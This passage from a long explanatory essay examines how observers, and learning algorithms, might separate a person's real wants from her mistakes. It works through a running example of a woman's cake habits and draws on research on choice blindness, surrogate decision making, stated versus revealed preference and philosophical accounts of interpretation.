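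The database also lists a successful replication of a study comparing Americans with Japanese. But FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias* quotes only the result that participants inferred an essay writer's attitude from the essay, which doesn't confirm a difference between the two countries. *Many Labs 2* as a whole concluded that location made little difference to whether findings replicated. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues dispute how much this shows about culture in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024).

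People in different cultures seem to think about minds similarly in some respects. In *Variation and Uniformity in Mental State Talk Across Three Languages*, Smith (2024) recorded English speakers in the United States, Mandarin speakers in China and Arabic speakers in Morocco talking about other people's minds. Speakers mentioned mental states about equally often in all three places. Those who mentioned them more often also scored higher on a test of reading expressions from photographs of eyes, although the total amount a person talked predicted scores slightly better.

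These results count against a close analogy between mind reading and reading print. Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, say that one of Heyes and Frith's premises is that mind reading varies between cultures as much as print reading does. Someone who has learned only English can't read a word of Arabic, but a student in Chicago can follow a story from Mysore and still disagree about the lawyer's character.

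### When duties look like wishes

People who follow a norm may privately dislike it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Suppose that all ten people in an office are tired of eating cake on every birthday, but each will refuse a slice only after a certain number of others have refused. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first person refuses, the second follows, and eventually nobody eats cake. If the first person's number is 1 instead of 0, nobody refuses and all ten go on eating cake. An observer would conclude that the office hates cake in the first case and loves it in the second, although the only difference is how bold one person is.

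Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Everyone in the cake example acts rationally, weighing the cake against the awkwardness of refusing it. The observer has seen them choose in too few environments, and offering them cake in private would help reveal their preferences. It would help less with people who have absorbed a norm so thoroughly that they follow it even when alone.

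Observers also tend to underestimate pressure even when they know about it. In an experiment summarised by Carleton College, Americans and Koreans judged the attitudes of people who had written essays for or against capital punishment. Even when the writers had no choice of side, Americans gave average ratings of 60.0 to those who wrote in favour and 23.0 to those who wrote against, while Koreans gave 55.4 and 26.2. The Koreans' ratings were further apart, at 59.6 and 17.4, when the writers did have a choice, so the Koreans made some allowance for the pressure but not nearly enough.

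An observer from another culture can also make the opposite mistake of seeing only obedience when someone is doing what she wants. Lavelle describes a study of third- and fourth-grade children in the United States. Asian-American children worked harder on puzzles a parent had picked for them than on puzzles they had picked themselves, while Anglo-American children did the reverse. An Anglo-American observer might assume that the first group was giving up its own wishes to please a parent. Lavelle argues that a desire to meet goals set by others is still one's own desire. Mindshaping has changed what these children want, as well as how they behave.

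Sometimes an observer sees no reaction to interpret. According to Lavelle, Iranian mothers often stay silent when a child misbehaves because open disagreement disturbs the family's harmony. A visitor could easily conclude that the mother doesn't mind.

### Can a norm show which way Ana's wants point?

Kuran's examples make it doubtful that people usually follow norms because they agree with them. If they did, scripts would separate Ana's wants from her mistakes quite easily. Otherwise, a script is mostly a record of what people do, and such a record fits a decomposition and its negation equally well.

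The flatmate can infer more from a weaker assumption, that people dislike disapproval whatever they think of the norms behind it. Suppose she sees Ana lower her voice in libraries and stand on the correct side of the escalator. Since Ana avoids disapproval when little else is at stake, she must be reasonably good at avoiding what she dislikes, so her β is positive.

In some offices, anyone who refuses birthday cake hears remarks about it. Let c be the value of a slice to Ana and r how much she dislikes the remarks. Under noisy rationality, her odds of taking the cake are exp(β(c + r)) to 1, where β measures how rational she is. If she takes it half the time, c is −r, so she dislikes the cake about as much as the remarks. An observer who didn't know the custom would think she was indifferent to cake.

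If Ana refuses nine times out of ten, the exponent must be about −2.2. With r and β set to 1 for convenience, c is −3.2. Two other versions of Ana, with different values for these parameters, would refuse just as often.

| What Ana is like | Value of cake (c) | Dislike of remarks (r) | How she decides | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes cake and remarks | −3.2 | 1 | Weighs both correctly | −3.2 + 1 = −2.2 |
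| Likes cake and remarks | 3.2 | −1 | Gets both backwards | −(3.2 − 1) = −2.2 |
| Likes cake, dislikes remarks | 3.2 | 1 | Gets only food backwards | −3.2 + 1 = −2.2 |

The flatmate can rule out the second Ana, who is the exact negation of the first, because she enjoys disapproval. The flatmate does not have to assume that Ana or anyone else approves of the birthday custom. An observer can therefore use norms to choose between a pair and its negation without assuming that people endorse the norms, as long as the observer knows whether people welcome one of the norms' consequences, such as disapproval.

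The third Ana is harder to exclude. She handles disapproval sensibly but has a scruple that makes her refuse food she would enjoy. To rule her out, the flatmate has to assume that Ana weighs food and remarks in the same way. That would be reasonable for most pairs of things, but many people have scruples about food. The flatmate's cultural scripts may also lead her to overlook this possibility, because they include giving in to cake as a familiar lapse but have no common name for wrongly refusing it.

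## What people say about their wants and mistakes

The flatmate could ask Ana about the cake. If Ana says, "I wish I hadn't eaten it," most people would take this as good evidence that eating it was a lapse.

### Why asking doesn't refute the theorem

What Ana says is part of her policy, so the negated Ana says the same things. The negated Ana loves cake and wants to say so, but she says the opposite. This explanation seems absurd, but the flatmate can rule it out only by assuming something about how people speak.

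In *Normative assumptions*, an essay on regret, Armstrong imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Armstrong treats these remarks as mere actions, which a person might value making regardless of what the words mean. If the person is fully rational, they value saying "happy" after a sword and "unhappy" after an iPhone. If they are fully anti-rational, they value saying the opposite. Neither case implies that they prefer the sword, because they never chose between the gifts.

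Armstrong then assumes that stated regret is accurate. The person must now prefer the sword, but they could still be anti-rational. An anti-rational person would want the sword and want to lie about it, but fail to lie. To deal with this, Armstrong lets the person influence which gift arrives. Someone who tries to get the sword and then says they wanted it is probably rational. They could still be good at getting gifts and bad at speaking, or the reverse, but such planners are more complicated. A preference for simplicity can therefore finally help favor the rational interpretation, especially if the person does the same thing many times.

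Ana already chooses her own food, so her case is easier. If her regret is accurate, she would have been better off without the cake that evening, and eating it was a mistake. This rules out two explanations of her behavior, that she loves cake and that she is content and likes each food at its own time.

### How far one sentence shifts the odds

Researchers who model conversation have a formula for the assumption that the flatmate needs. In the *Rational Speech Acts* framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, speaking is a noisily rational choice like any other. Speakers tend to pick the words that would best lead a listener to the truth. Applied to wants, the probability that someone with reward function R says u is

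P(u | R) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(R | u) − cost(u)])

L₀(R | u) is the probability that a listener who took the words u at face value would assign to R, and the cost is the effort or embarrassment of saying them. Taking α to be positive assumes sincerity, meaning that people are more likely to say a sentence the better it conveys what they actually want. This assumption plays the same role for speech as a positive β does for other choices.

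Suppose Ana will say either "I wish I hadn't eaten it" or "That was worth it", and she loses nothing by saying either. A listener who took her at face value would be 90% sure that she wants health if she said the first, and 90% sure that she loves cake if she said the second. The flatmate starts, as before, with odds of 3 to 1 that Ana wants health.

| α | Chance of regret if she wants health | Chance of regret if she loves cake | Odds that she wants health, after the regret |
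|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 243 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 to 1 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 to 3 |

If α = 1, the flatmate can learn from one sentence what 100 days of meals couldn't show, but if α = −1, the same sentence supports the opposite conclusion. The flatmate can't find the sign of α by asking Ana whether she means what she says, because a speaker with a negative α would also say yes.

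People's α varies with the situation. Armstrong mentions someone thanking a beloved but formal relative for a present, where the thanks are weak evidence of whether the person likes it. Suppose that half of what people say about cake at the table is ritual, and that in those cases Ana would express regret whatever she wanted. The chances of regret become 0.95 and 0.55, and the odds rise only to about 5 to 1. One commenter on the essay imagined a person who regrets every choice, whose regrets wouldn't change the odds at all. Armstrong concedes that this dependence on context undoes much of the gain from simplicity, since an accurate account of when people mean what they say would be complicated.

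Asking people which of their statements they mean leads to a regress, because their answers may be insincere too. In a sequel also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers collecting people's statements and labelling the lies and half-truths. But someone who misleads others about being racist can also mislead them about whether she was telling the truth, and if other people do the labelling, their biases affect the labels.

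Armstrong suggests a way round this in *Using lying to detect human values*. People who claim a value they don't have often grimace and hesitate, as they do when they lie about facts. Factual lies can be checked, so an observer could learn the signs of lying from them and then look for those signs when people talk about what they want. This assumes that the two kinds of lying look alike, which is a normative assumption but a fairly modest one. A commenter objected that people who claim values they lack mostly aren't lying, because they sincerely believe that they are kind or love animals and overlook their own conduct.

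The commenter's objection shows that the sincerity assumption requires Ana both to say what she believes about her wants and to be right about them.

### What Ana can add by talking

If Ana is honest and knows herself, she can tell the flatmate in a minute what would otherwise take many experiments to learn. She can say that she eats fruit in the morning because she can carry it to the bus, so the flatmate doesn't need to test this by wrapping the cake in paper. She can also say what she would have chosen if there had been yoghurt.

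What Ana regrets can show which kind of mistake she made. Armstrong points out that people sometimes regret an outcome and sometimes their own action. If Ana says that the cake was stale, she had a false belief about the cake. If she says that she knew it was a mistake as she cut the slice, the problem was weak will rather than a false belief, and fresher cake would not have helped.

Ana might also say that she does want the cake but wishes she didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such wishes *second-order desires* and gave the example of a drug addict who hates his craving. A reward function with one number for each food has no obvious way to represent such a wish. Even if Ana is honest, the flatmate would still have to decide whether to count the craving, the wish to be rid of it, or both.

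Ana can also correct a wrong guess. If the flatmate has never considered that Ana eats cake in the evening because her grandmother always did, watching her for more evenings won't reveal it. But Ana can mention it in passing, and the flatmate can then add that explanation to the list and start again.

Stated reasons help less when people disagree about what counts as a reason. Armstrong imagines three versions of an experiment in which people offer more money for the same product. In the first they have just heard a high random number, in the second the seller has complimented them, and in the third the seller compliments them while the whole exchange is broadcast to the world. He would call the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between, although the behaviour is much the same in all three. A listener who accepts "I paid more because he was kind to me"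 as an explanation but hears "I paid more because I had just heard a high number" as admitting a mistake already has views about what should matter to people.

### Learning what "want" means

Ana and her flatmate can talk about wants only because they both know the word "want". Suppose a visitor who doesn't speak their language notices that people say "blick" whenever they reach for something. The word might mean "I want this", if people usually reach for what they want, or "I dislike this", if they usually reach for what they dislike. Both translations fit every later use. A visitor who writes "want" in her dictionary has assumed that β is positive.

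Philosophers who study *radical interpretation*, such as Donald Davidson, argue more generally that nobody can work out what a speaker's words mean without attributing beliefs and wants to the speaker at the same time. Children are in a similar position to the visitor, and probably learn "oops" and "I wish I hadn't" from spilled milk and burnt fingers, where everyone around them agrees about what went wrong. By the time two people share a language, they already agree about wants in many plain cases.

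So testimony can't establish the assumption that makes it informative, but it can extend that assumption from plain cases to disputed ones. When Ana says "I wish I hadn't" about the cake, she classes eating it as a mistake, like burning her fingers. The flatmate can accept this without knowing whether tiredness affects eating the way it affects catching buses. But she has to assume that Ana means the same thing by the phrase both times, which isn't certain, since people who say "I really shouldn't have" about cake often smile in a way they wouldn't after burning themselves.

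### Do people know why they chose?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known example, researchers posed as consumer surveyors and asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair about four times as often as the left-most, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no subject mentioned position, and virtually all denied its effect when asked. The subjects gave other reasons for their choices.

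*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite this study against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. The argument has some merit, since the stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no reason to want one pair more than another, and position affected only how they picked. A shopper who is wrong about the effect of position may still know that she wants stockings that last. But the flatmate also hopes to learn from Ana which of her choices are mistakes, and the shoppers denied an influence that most people would call a mistake.

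Experiments on *choice blindness* seem to go further. In the original study, from 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they swapped it for the other by sleight of hand. People pointed out the swap only 13% of the time. Otherwise they mostly explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that these explanations didn't differ significantly from those people gave for real choices, on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotion. Researchers have replicated the effect in a variety of domains, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014).

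But a person can notice a swap and not mention it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, detection among 87 adolescents was about 10% at the time and 55 to 58% when the researchers asked afterwards. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility directly by asking 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapping the chosen picture on 8 of 30 trials. People reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. When the researchers later explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened about as much at unreported swaps as at reported ones.

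Ten of the 41 never reported a swap. Nine of those ten later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

The evidence is weaker for faces, which the 2005 study used. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, the participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so their failure to identify the rest could be forgetting or real choice blindness. People may also suspect swaps on a computer screen more readily than a card trick by a friendly experimenter.

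Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know their own choices better than the original studies suggested. But participants who noticed a swap and went along with it still gave reasons for something they hadn't chosen, so they violated the sincerity assumption's requirement of honesty rather than self-knowledge. A listener who relied on participants' explanations would have been misled whether or not they had noticed the swap.

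The best defence of self-report comes from five studies with 1,144 people by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

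Participants might have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an observer could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers were less accurate, with correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't see.

The task favoured accurate self-reports, since the attributes were laid out in a table and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. About half of the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly (to 0.75 and 0.82).

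A more important limit for Ana's case is that Morris and colleagues checked people's reports against a model of their choices. Suppose someone always gives great weight to a smart kitchen but considers this a mistake. She still counts as accurate if she reports the weight correctly. The studies therefore show that people can describe what drives their choices, but not that they know which of those choices serve what they want. The researchers did ask participants how one *should* choose, but left the answers out of their analysis.

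### When people say one thing and pay for another

Economists have long preferred to infer what people want from what they buy rather than from what they say. They call the choices people say they would make *stated preferences* and the choices they actually make *revealed preferences*, and the two often differ. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 28 studies, the economist James Murphy and colleagues found that people typically said they would pay about 1.35 times what they paid when the money was real.

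Payments seem to be better evidence than words when someone promises a researcher 20 euros for a good cause and then gives 15, but words can help explain choices that conflict. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members on a monthly contract went so rarely that they paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. Signing the contract and staying at home are both revealed preferences, and they conflict. If a member says that she meant to go more often, her statement explains both, and an economist who ignores it has to find some other reason for the contract.

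Armstrong and Mindermann regard revealed preference as an often acceptable approximation that can be taken too far, since people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail. Treating what people say as the standard would go too far in the other direction. Both standards assume where the errors are. When what someone says they want conflicts with what they eat for dinner, an economist assumes the mistake is in what they said, while a sympathetic flatmate assumes it is in what they ate.

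People may sometimes have no settled preference for either to reveal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) stresses that people construct their preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Taya and colleagues also note that in choice-blindness experiments, people sometimes come to like an option swapped in for the one they chose more within seconds. If Ana hadn't thought about the cake until her flatmate asked, her regret might have begun with the question, and it could still be genuine the next time she opens the fridge.

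## Judging whether an inferred preference is correct

Suppose the flatmate has considered everything, including Ana's regret, and concluded that Ana wants to be healthy. The flatmate can check this conclusion the way people usually do, by predicting what Ana will do next, asking others who know Ana, or asking Ana herself.

### Prediction, agreement and endorsement

The flatmate thinks Ana eats cake in the evening because she is tired. To test this, she persuades Ana to nap before dinner and correctly predicts that Ana will choose fruit instead. But someone who thinks Ana loves cake and has a needless scruple about eating it could have made the same prediction. If the scruple affects Ana only when she is rested, a nap would bring it back.

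The flatmate still learned from the experiment that Ana doesn't eat cake only because the bakery sells it cheaply after five, since she would then have eaten it after the nap as well. A successful prediction is evidence that an observer has part of someone's policy right. But the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already predicts the whole policy perfectly and still can't choose a decomposition, so more successful predictions wouldn't help the flatmate choose one either.

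Suppose five of Ana's friends all say she wants to be healthy. Each is right about such things 80% of the time, and the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand. If the friends reached their opinions independently, the odds that Ana wants to be healthy are 4⁵ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. If they all rely on the assumption that people make their mistakes when they are tired, and this assumption has an 80% chance of being right about Ana, five opinions are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds are only 4 to 1. Real friends' opinions are partly independent. The friends have seen Ana on different occasions, so their agreement makes it less likely that the flatmate misremembered something or projected her own tastes onto Ana.

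When Ana agrees with her flatmate's explanation of her choice, she adds evidence that her friends lack, because only she feels her cravings. But people can be wrong about why they choose things, and Ana may agree because she grew up with the same ideas about cake as her flatmate.

Sometimes nobody can ask the person what they want, as when a patient is unconscious. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains why no way of predicting such a patient's wishes can be validated for certain. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and if the patient dies, nobody can ask afterwards. If the patient recovers, the answer may differ from the one they would have given before, because the illness may have changed them. Ana's case is a milder version. If the flatmate stops buying cake and Ana thanks her a year later,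 Ana may have wanted this all along, or she may have lost her taste for cake in the meantime.

### How often relatives and partners guess right

Researchers can't question unconscious patients, so they usually describe an imagined situation to people who can still answer and ask what treatment they would want. They then ask each person's *surrogate*, the relative or friend who would decide for them, to predict the answer. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops.

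The review *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's treatment preferences 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

To find out how much of this accuracy came from knowing the patient, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. (Both figures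 are above 68%, probably because the scenarios that suited the comparison were easier than average.)

A high score may therefore mean only that most people want the same thing. A later study of imagined strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reported how 200 pairs answered. We can calculate from its counts how well an observer would have scored by giving the most popular answer for every patient.

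| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates right | Most popular answer right |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% (take the drug) |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% (refuse the procedure) |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% (refuse the trial) |

The comparison is a little unfair to the surrogates, who didn't know which answer would be most popular. The researchers also calculated *kappa*, a measure of agreement that subtracts what one would expect by chance. In the first scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the surrogates predicted that their patient would. If one matched patients and surrogates at random, they would agree 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. Kappa is the improvement on this figure divided by the largest possible improvement:

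κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Five patients refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates predicted the refusal. In the fourth scenario, about a different kind of trial, kappa was −0.02.

Newer studies give similar results. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles and found a median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. The 100% came from an experiment with only 14 pairs, in which every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. This suggests that some errors come from failing to picture the situation and have little to do with misjudging the person. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025)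 used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three statistical models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation. All three did better than the person's own partner, including one that used only demographic data, but the best was right only about 71% of the time.

Partners know something about each other as individuals. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked people to predict how much another person would agree with 21 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a scale from 1 to 7. Without special instructions, partners' predictions correlated at 0.33 on average with the other person's actual answers, compared with 0.07 for strangers. Partners did better at predicting how much the other person liked 37 activities, such as bowling and washing dishes, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.68 in two experiments. Some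 of that accuracy must come from knowing what people in general like, since hardly anyone likes washing dishes.

Eyal and colleagues mainly tested whether imagining being another person helps people judge that person more accurately. In nine experiments on predicting someone's opinions and tastes, it didn't. Participants who did so were slightly less accurate on one of three measures, with no reliable difference on the other two. Of 336 people who read about such experiments beforehand, about two-thirds had predicted that it would improve accuracy. Participants were also much too confident in their predictions, whether or not the researchers had told them to imagine being the other person. Eyal and colleagues also mention a 1987 study in which husbands and wives would have predicted each other better by giving their own answers, because married people tend to be alike.

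In a final experiment, people became more accurate after talking to the other person, but not after imagining that person's perspective. The review *Through a looking glass darkly* also recommends getting the other person's perspective directly, as the most widely effective method. Both support the flatmate's decision to ask Ana about the cake.

It is harder to explain why discussing medical treatment helps so little, though the evidence is mixed. Clayton and colleagues list two early studies, of 50 and 300 pairs, in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate. In a third study they list, of 2,750 pairs, such discussions made surrogates less likely to say they were unsure but no less likely to be wrong. *I Wish I Knew* draws the same conclusion from earlier research. Perhaps people who talk about dying rarely get as far as the particular question a doctor would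 ask, so the surrogate may feel well informed without knowing the answer.

Surrogates are not at fault for some of their errors, because patients change their minds. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A surrogate who remembers perfectly what a patient said in January may be wrong about what the patient would say in June.

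People seem to be good at guessing what most people want but only moderately good at guessing how one person differs from the rest. None of these studies shows whether people can separate wants from mistakes, because the researchers counted a prediction as right if it matched the patient's answer. Suppose a patient refuses a ventilator because of a passing fear that she would reject on reflection. A surrogate who looks past the fear and predicts that she would want the ventilator would be counted as wrong.

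### When people disagree about what is rational

Two observers may know exactly what someone chose and said about the choice, yet disagree about whether it was a mistake. The economist Maurice Allais devised an example, now called the Allais paradox. In the textbook version, people first choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people take the chance of five million.

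Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the values that someone places on winning nothing, one million and five million. If people weigh each outcome by its probability, the first choice implies that

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀

The second choice implies that

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and therefore 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁

These contradict each other, so no set of values explains both choices. One explanation is that the planner is flawed and people give too much weight to certainty. Another is that the reward function is wrong. Going home with nothing may feel far worse after turning down a certain million than after losing a long shot. If these are two different outcomes with different values, the contradiction disappears and nobody has made a mistake. The flatmate has the same choice when she decides whether cake in the evening is a lapse or a different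 thing to Ana from cake in the morning.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied what people think of such choices. People disagreed, and some switched sides after hearing an argument. This is a problem for endorsement as a test, because those who switched would endorse one account of their choice before the argument and another after it. Counting only the later answer, on the grounds that the person had thought for longer, may not solve this, because a good argument for the opposite side might have moved them the other way.

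People are also worse at noticing their own biases than other people's, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. So Ana may be least reliable on the question that matters most to her flatmate, whether a particular choice was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that psychologists discovered many biases only recently. If people intuitively understood human error well, they would probably have noticed long ago that an irrelevant number can change what they will pay for chocolate.

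Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such judgements vary with culture, personality and even the wording of the question. If so, two careful observers could reach different conclusions about Ana even if neither has overlooked anything. Whether one of them must be wrong depends on what makes such a conclusion correct.

### Values as real features of the mind

The simplest answer is that Ana's mind stores how good things are for her, and this helps guide what she does. An inference is correct if it matches what is stored. On this *realist* account, the theorem limits what people can learn from behaviour, but they can still be right. They would escape the theorem if they were born with, or otherwise acquired, assumptions that happened to be true.

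Natural selection may have given people roughly correct assumptions, because helping the two Anas can have very different results even though prediction can't tell them apart. A parent who thought a screaming baby wanted to be left hungry might have predicted the screaming perfectly, but the baby could still have died.

Natural selection favours keeping relatives alive, whatever they want. People who assumed that all their relatives wanted to be healthy would have raised more children than people who indulged a relative's real love of risk or idleness. Armstrong and Mindermann, discussing a different proposal, consider it certain that human goals differ from evolution's. So evolution could have made nearly everyone believe that Ana wants to be healthy even if she really prefers cake. A realist could try to settle the matter by examining Ana's brain, but would still need a rule for recognising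 a value, and nothing in her brain may fit that rule.

### Values as the best interpretation

Several philosophers hold that what someone wants is settled by the best interpretation of that person, and that there is no hidden fact for the interpretation to match. Donald Davidson held that we can understand other people only with charity, by which he meant assuming that most of their beliefs are true and that their attitudes mostly fit together. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed several principles for answering. Karl's actions should mostly serve his wants, given his beliefs. His beliefs and wants should make sense for someone with his history, and what he says should mostly be truthful.

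To take Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and wants. Armstrong regards splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function as much the same stance, except that Dennett takes it to predict people and Armstrong to find out what would satisfy them. This difference matters because prediction alone gives no reason to prefer an interpretation to its negation. Dennett can prefer one only because he assumes from the start that agents are mostly rational.

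If this account is right, people can infer preferences despite the theorem. Any reward function is still compatible with Ana's behaviour, but most would be terrible interpretations of her. Charity would be the missing assumption, and nobody could object that it might be false, because it would be part of what it means to want something.

However, charity may not be enough to identify a single interpretation of Ana. Suppose an interpreter assumes that Ana means to speak truthfully and counts her mistakes on an ordinary day, including her evening remark that she wishes she hadn't eaten the cake.

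| What Ana is like | Fruit in the morning | Cake in the evening | "I wish I hadn't" | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants health | Right | Mistake | True | 1 |
| Loves cake at any hour | Mistake | Right | False | 2 |
| Likes each food at its own time | Right | Right | False | 1 |

Charity counts against the cake-lover explanation, which watching meals could never do. But the health-seeker and contented Ana explanations are tied. Without the remark, the contented Ana explanation would have won because it would have attributed no mistakes to her. An interpreter who cares only about making people rational will always be drawn to explanations in which everyone wants to do exactly what they do.

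Lewis's requirement that wants should make sense excludes absurd cases, such as someone wanting to miss her bus. It doesn't help much with cake after dinner, which is a sensible thing to want. To choose between the two interpretations of Ana, the interpreter has to decide whether making a false remark is a worse mistake than eating an unwanted slice of cake, and different interpreters may decide differently. A defender of this account could reply that there is then no fact about which interpretation is correct, but even if that is true, the flatmate still has to decide whether to buy cake.

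### Values as partly defined by shared assumptions

Armstrong suggests that the assumptions people share are part of the definition of human values. He thinks the ways people model each other exist in the world to be discovered, but human values don't. His account is close to Davidson's and Lewis's, but they appeal to general principles of good interpretation, while he starts from the assumptions people actually make, however untidy. His definition also includes people's own judgements of what is better or worse, and their wishes about what to want.

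The earlier comparison with computer files fits this account well. If files are whatever the file viewer displays, someone still has to define what counts as opening the viewer and how a pattern of light on the screen corresponds to a file, but nobody concludes that files are therefore unreal.

Files can also have something like a negated pair. Suppose a disk stores every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, and the viewer flips them back. The user sees the usual documents, so the flip doesn't matter to her. But someone who reads the disk without the viewer will get nonsense unless she knows about the flip, just as someone who wants to help Ana needs to know the sign of R. The comparison is imperfect because engineers chose the disk's format and could describe it in a manual. Nobody designed Ana, so the closest thing to a manual for her is what people generally assume about each other.

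On Armstrong's account, people escape the problem because their shared assumptions help determine what counts as the right answer. The theorem remains true, since an observer who didn't share those assumptions still couldn't learn anything about values from behaviour. Armstrong's account explains better than the others why people infer preferences so well in ordinary cases.

But widely shared judgments about what others want have also been wrong. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and many people at the time would have agreed that a man who loved another man was ill and didn't really want what he seemed to want. If shared assumptions define values, it is hard to see how those people were mistaken about him.

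One critic put a similar objection to Armstrong directly. He said he would reject any AI that inferred someone's values merely from the critic's own current model of that person, since that model might rest on bad information or confused philosophy. Armstrong shares this worry and replies that the definition should also give weight to people's wishes about their own wants and to their broader ideals, such as wanting everyone to live happy and worthwhile lives. In 1973, people could have used these wishes and ideals to argue that the common view was a mistake.

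But this requires someone to decide which of people's judgements express their ideals and which are prejudice or error. Those judgements are themselves behaviour, so the theorem applies to the people making them as much as to Ana.

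## Writing assumptions about human error into a learning algorithm

A machine starts without a human mind or an upbringing, so its programmers have to decide what it will assume about human error. They have tried roughly five kinds of assumption, which the table lists from most to least restrictive, though the order in the middle is debatable.

| What the programmer assumes | What the algorithm still has to find | How the assumption fails |
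|---|---|---|
| Full rationality | Wants | Every slip counts as a want |
| Noisy rationality | Wants and the amount of noise | Regular mistakes count as wants |
| A list of named biases | Wants and the strength of each bias | An error missing from the list looks like a want, or like another bias |
| Limited computation | Wants and how much thinking costs | Errors that more thought wouldn't cure look like wants |
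| One planner, learned from data | Wants and nearly everything about the planner | Predictions are good, but the wants can be anything |

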